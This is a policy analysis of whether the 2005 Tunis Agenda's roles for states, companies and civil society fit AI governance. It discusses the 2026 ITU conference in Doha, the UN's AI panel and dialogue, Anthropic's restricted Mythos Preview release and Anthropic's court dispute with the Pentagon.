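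The ITU is a much older venue and already has a mandate on AI. In 2022 its member states adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications, at their conference in Bucharest. The United States had helped start this work by submitting a joint draft with Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). European governments submitted another draft, and the final text combined the two.

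Four years later, the United States tried to reverse the resolution's direction. Before the ITU's next conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, it proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removing references to shared concerns, and prohibiting ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who defends the existing resolution, describes the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. Five other proposals, which Rutkowski calls modest, came from African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam.

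The United States repeated the February argument in its proposal to the ITU's conference, which decides what the agency's staff and study groups work on. The proposal could therefore have had direct effects, whereas the General Assembly's Panel only writes reports. A ban would have restricted the ITU itself, regardless of what its other members wanted to discuss there.

ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) say the conference ended with a consensus on AI. According to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), this was one of several agreements among the 179 member states present that will determine the agency's work programmes. The agreed priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, and more technical expertise in developing countries, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network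 Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

Work on technical standards could continue under the old resolution or under a new one that forbids work on regulation and ethics, so these priorities don't show whether the United States got its way. The adopted text would show this, but the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts, which record the conference's decisions, to authorized users. Although 158 states signed the Final Acts, most of the companies and civil society groups that the decisions may affect can't yet read them. This excludes those groups more effectively than anything in the Tunis wording does.

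The older dispute over Internet governance was also on the agenda in Doha, where some proposals concerned the ITU's role in domain name security and Internet identifiers, CircleID reports. The Internet Society opposed giving the ITU work that multistakeholder institutions and standards bodies already do. It could ask governments to leave that work to the existing institutions. The United States made a broader demand about AI, since it objected to the UN's involvement in governance without proposing in the General Assembly that another international body take on that role.

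### The decisions due in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. Its co-chairs have to find the "common understandings" that the UN General Assembly asked for. The resolution does not specify what happens if they fail. UN negotiators usually seek consensus, which would let the United States, or any other government, delay or weaken the text. The co-chairs also have to decide how other stakeholders contribute. They could publish drafts and invite comments, as the leaders of the WSIS+20 review did until its last weeks, or merely pass on the summary of the Geneva meeting.

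The results go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide at the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Neither body has an expiry date, and the Panel's first members serve until 11 February 2029. Supporters of the two bodies would have a large majority if the countries that backed the Panel in 2026 voted the same way again. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may be consulted before the decision but will have no vote.

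## Whether the Tunis division of roles fits AI

Governments agreed on a working definition of Internet governance in 2005 and reaffirmed it in the WSIS+20 review, but they have not agreed on one for AI governance. Many people take the term to mean regulation, as Wolfgang Kleinwächter notes in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review for the German domain name registry. The Tunis list gives states authority over "Internet-related public policy issues", but nobody can tell how far a similar claim to authority over AI would reach until governments agree on what AI governance covers.

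But a definition would not settle who decides. Governments' commitment to the 2005 definition "has not been uniform or deep", according to ISOC LIVE's *Understanding Internet Governance* (2025), the notice for a panel of WGIG veterans.

### Two camps

Kleinwächter describes two camps. One is rooted in the Internet community and wants to build on the principles of Internet governance. The other comes more from business, the newer technology companies and academic computer science, and thinks AI needs its own principles.

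Kleinwächter argues for building on the Tunis definition. In GISWatch's *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere*, he argues that its essence applies to AI because it covers the use of the Internet as well as its technical evolution, and AI involves using the Internet. At a WGIG reunion, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025), he divided the definition into three elements: all groups take part, they share norms and decision-making, and they consider technical and policy questions together. He sees no need to start again, since none of these elements depends on domain names.

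AI's use of the Internet is a weak reason to conclude that Internet governance covers AI. Banks use the Internet, but banking supervision is not a branch of Internet governance, and many AI models run on computers with no connection. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) avoids this problem by arguing from experience with the Internet. He concludes that AI governance should create places where different groups exchange knowledge, include developing countries from the start, and give civil society a seat. This is good advice for almost any global negotiation, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a company may release a dangerous model.

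The other camp argues that institutions designed around the domain name system are a poor model for AI governance. In its view, the Internet's critical resources are names and addresses that somebody must coordinate, while those of AI are data and algorithms, which by their nature elude global coordination. New AI applications also reach the market quickly and create new problems.

Kleinwächter names no members of this camp, but some of the best arguments for it come from Internet veterans. Several spoke at an IGF session in June 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). Drake, who had helped to write the WGIG's definition, warned against treating each new technology like the last, as if the rules for the telegraph would suit the telephone and then television. He wanted someone to map which Internet principles fit which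 uses of AI before anyone assumed that the principles applied. Andrew Campling, who follows Internet standards and governance, would look at the failures of social media instead of starting from the Internet, and would begin with a duty of care for companies and the precautionary principle.

Renata Mielli, who coordinates the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, began such a map by reviewing the committee's ten principles for the Internet. She thought that human rights, democratic governance, universal access, diversity and interoperability carry over to AI, but that net neutrality, under which network operators treat all traffic alike, does not. The rule that protects those who only carry traffic from blame for what others do with it does not carry over either, because with AI someone has to trace responsibility along a chain of developers and users. If Mielli is right, broad values transfer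 more easily than rules about responsibility, and a list of roles is closer to a rule about responsibility than to a broad value.

### How the two technologies differ

If two networks on the public Internet claim the same addresses, traffic goes to the wrong place, so every network benefits from following a common register. Drake made the same point about older technologies. States had to prevent radio interference and connect their telephone networks, so they cooperated even when they disagreed about how. He could not see which parts of AI absolutely require such cooperation, since two companies can train models without agreeing on anything.

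AI does resemble the Internet in one way, because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, need common protocols to work with one another. At the same session, Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, pointed to two such protocols, one for exchanges between agents and one for supplying them with context. He added that careful protocols could help establish which agent was responsible for an outcome.

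Safety may also require coordination. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,384 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But the incentives differ from those of the common address system, where a network that leaves cuts itself off. An AI company that carries on while its rivals slow down may gain a lead. Engineers could run the address system largely by voluntary agreement, but joint restraint probably needs someone to check and enforce it, which favours a larger role for states.

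The comparison also depends on who the engineers are. Internet engineers often worked for companies, but they wrote their standards in open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which adopts them by "rough consensus" rather than majority vote. Roxana Radu, another speaker at the session, said that the largest AI companies seem to prefer writing their own standards. Drake did not expect American and Chinese companies to join an "AI engineering task force".

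Some AI experts are independent. University researchers sit on the Scientific Panel, and the July statement shows that company engineers sometimes speak for themselves. But the strongest models belong to companies, and outsiders need permission to examine them closely, whereas internet engineers could read the protocols they were arguing about.

Governments also became involved earlier in AI than in the internet. Kleinwächter recalls that Jon Postel, the engineer who administered the early domain name system, handed management of more than 100 national domains to people he trusted, without involving any government. AI companies are growing at a time when governments already have laws, strategies and rival forums. Kleinwächter counts seven international platforms for discussing AI, with few links between them.

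This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because the US government held a veto over the root zone file until 2016. According to CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026*, states also increasingly exercise power over the Internet's core resources through security policy and criminal law, often outside the usual institutions. AI thus has more in common with today's Internet than with the Internet of Postel's time. However, defenders of private management in Tunis could point to arrangements that already worked, while AI companies have no comparable system of shared management to defend.

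### The five statements applied to AI

Governments wrote the list of roles in paragraph 35 for the Internet and have never agreed to extend it, so applying it to AI is a thought experiment based on its wording.

The statement on states is more accurate as a description of law than of power. Only public authorities can make binding rules, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. Most states, however, have no leading AI developer on their territory. They can restrict a service at home but have little influence over how a foreign company trains the model behind it. When the Scientific Panel first met, in Madrid in April 2026, Spain's prime minister complained that five American companies dominate the field. His complaint resembles the one about the root zone in 2005, because in both cases states with equal rights depend on decisions made in one country.

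A role in the "technical and economic fields" is too narrow for companies. The developer of a widely used model decides what it will refuse to do, who may use it and how much outsiders learn about its risks. These choices affect the public much as regulation does. The role also comes without duties. Vittorio Bertola, the youngest member of the WGIG, said at the reunion that companies had made money by turning the Internet into walled gardens and nobody could stop them "because we had no stick". That warning applies at least as strongly to AI, where a few companies hold more of the technology than they do on the Internet.

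Civil society does work "especially at community level" in some places. *From Dialogue to Action* (Magabe, 2026) describes Tanzanian projects on mental health screening and education. But as in 2005, the wording is a poor fit for groups that work on international rules, and it can make their absence seem normal. According to DENIC, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission includes senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia but no civil society representatives.

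A "facilitating role" suits the UN, whose Global Dialogue mainly brings people together. It is a poor fit for the World AI Cooperation Organization and for the European Union, which makes law for its members and has its own AI Office to enforce it.

The last statement, on international organizations that develop technical standards "and relevant policies", fits AI well. Anyone who writes a standard for testing whether a model is safe has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a policy choice. But the statement also assumes that such organizations set the standards that matter, and Radu's observation about large companies suggests that in AI they may not.

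### Who should have decided on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic let about 50 organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, which was meant to give defenders a head start. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the programme a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

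Anthropic could reasonably call this a "technical and economic" decision. It owned the model, no law obliged it to sell, and it based the restriction on technical tests. But the decision is hard to treat as purely commercial because it also affected public security. It determined whose software was repaired first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. People outside the company also bore the risks. A general release could have helped attackers, while a restricted one left other organizations without the same protection.

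The US government evidently saw a public interest in who got access to Anthropic's Mythos. The White House objected when Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more organizations, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. It feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government. In June it admitted about 150 organizations, more than it had planned when the White House objected. It said it had first worked for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

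If paragraph 35 ranks the participants, states should have had the final say once public security was at stake. But an objection from the White House does not have the force of law. Paragraph 35 also gives every state the same right, while the American government had influence because the company is American and federal agencies used the model. A government elsewhere whose hospitals ran the same faulty software probably had much less influence.

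If the list only divides labour, as the flexible reading holds, each group should have contributed what it knew best, with Anthropic testing the model, maintainers repairing the software and governments judging the danger to the public. The June expansion came fairly close to this. But Anthropic chose whom to consult, and the collaborators it listed included no civil society groups and no government except the American one. Outsiders can cite the flexible reading when they ask to be included, but it gives them no way to secure a place.

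### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The White House objected to wider access partly as a customer. Paragraph 35 does not address a state that buys the technology it also has authority to regulate. This dual role led to a much harsher dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Metz writes in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government cited national security and would accept no restrictions. In February and March 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. It also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's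 products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and the results conflict. In August a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the defence secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands unless the court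 agrees. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Reading the list as a ranking seems to favour the Pentagon, because few matters are more clearly public policy than the use of armed force. But a state's authority over how its army uses AI does not obviously include a right to buy a company's product on any terms, or to punish a refusal. The list also treats each state as a single actor, yet the California judge and the defence secretary both exercised the authority of the United States and disagreed. The Pentagon itself was divided, since the National Security Agency, which is part of it, was using Mythos Preview in the spring.

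On the flexible reading, the government would lead on defence and listen to people with relevant knowledge. Retired officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google did get a hearing, but by filing briefs in court. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue could not have given them one, because neither may deal with military AI.

### Proposals for assigning roles

Kleinwächter, like the participants in the first NETmundial meeting, would let roles vary with the issue, so that "for each topic a special governance model has to be designed". Alejandro Pisanty, another WGIG veteran, would first ask which existing rules cover a use of AI, such as those for medical devices. Cerf would base the level of oversight on the risk to users. These ideas work best where a use of AI falls within an established field, and are less helpful for a model like Mythos Preview, which is at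 once a commercial product, a security tool and a potential weapon.

*Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, which Hickock (2026) wrote with three co-authors for MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance, assigns tasks in the Global Dialogue to different groups. Civil society and academia would bring local needs into the agenda, engineers would judge what is technically feasible, companies would uphold new norms and coordinate their efforts, and international bodies would align their work. This improves on paragraph 35 by giving engineers a separate role and companies a duty. But the proposal assigns no task to governments, although the UN's question mentioned them first, so it doesn't address the issue that divided negotiators in Tunis.

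Reformers also want to test whether participation has any effect. Jovan Kurbalija, who served on the WGIG, complained at the reunion that contributions now vanish into a "governance Bermuda Triangle", and suggested using AI to trace whether they reach the final text. Hickock asks the UN to publish a timetable, all written submissions and an explanation of how they influenced decisions. Magabe, writing after the first Global Dialogue, wants smaller groups and poorer countries to "shape agendas rather than simply respond to them". The UN could adopt such tests without first settling whether the Tunis list is a ranking, because even a government that insists on making the final decision can explain why it rejected a proposal.

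In May 2026 EuroDIG, the European regional version of the IGF, made a more modest proposal to address the gap between Internet and AI institutions. It suggested "non-voting liaisons" between the Scientific Panel and the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the forum's yearly meeting. Each has 40 members. Kleinwächter reports that the Panel's only Internet governance expert is its co-chair Maria Ressa, who also helped lead a senior IGF panel. The advisory group has put off discussing the proposal. Liaisons would cost little and might prevent duplicated work, but they would not give anyone a new role in decisions.

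Critics object that open participation favours those who can afford it. Campling told the IGF session that dominant companies join such processes only when it benefits them, and can drag out the talks until the result no longer matters. Hickock, who advocates participation, acknowledges that civil society and academic groups, especially from poorer countries, have limited money, and asks the UN to help with travel and visas, allow online participation and hold consultations at existing meetings.

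They could add that closed processes, such as the ITU's commission, don't keep companies out. But travel money would not stop a company from stalling. Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would ever agree to limit themselves, and he found part of an answer in the history of the domain name system. He said companies finally sat down with engineers and civil society because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules.
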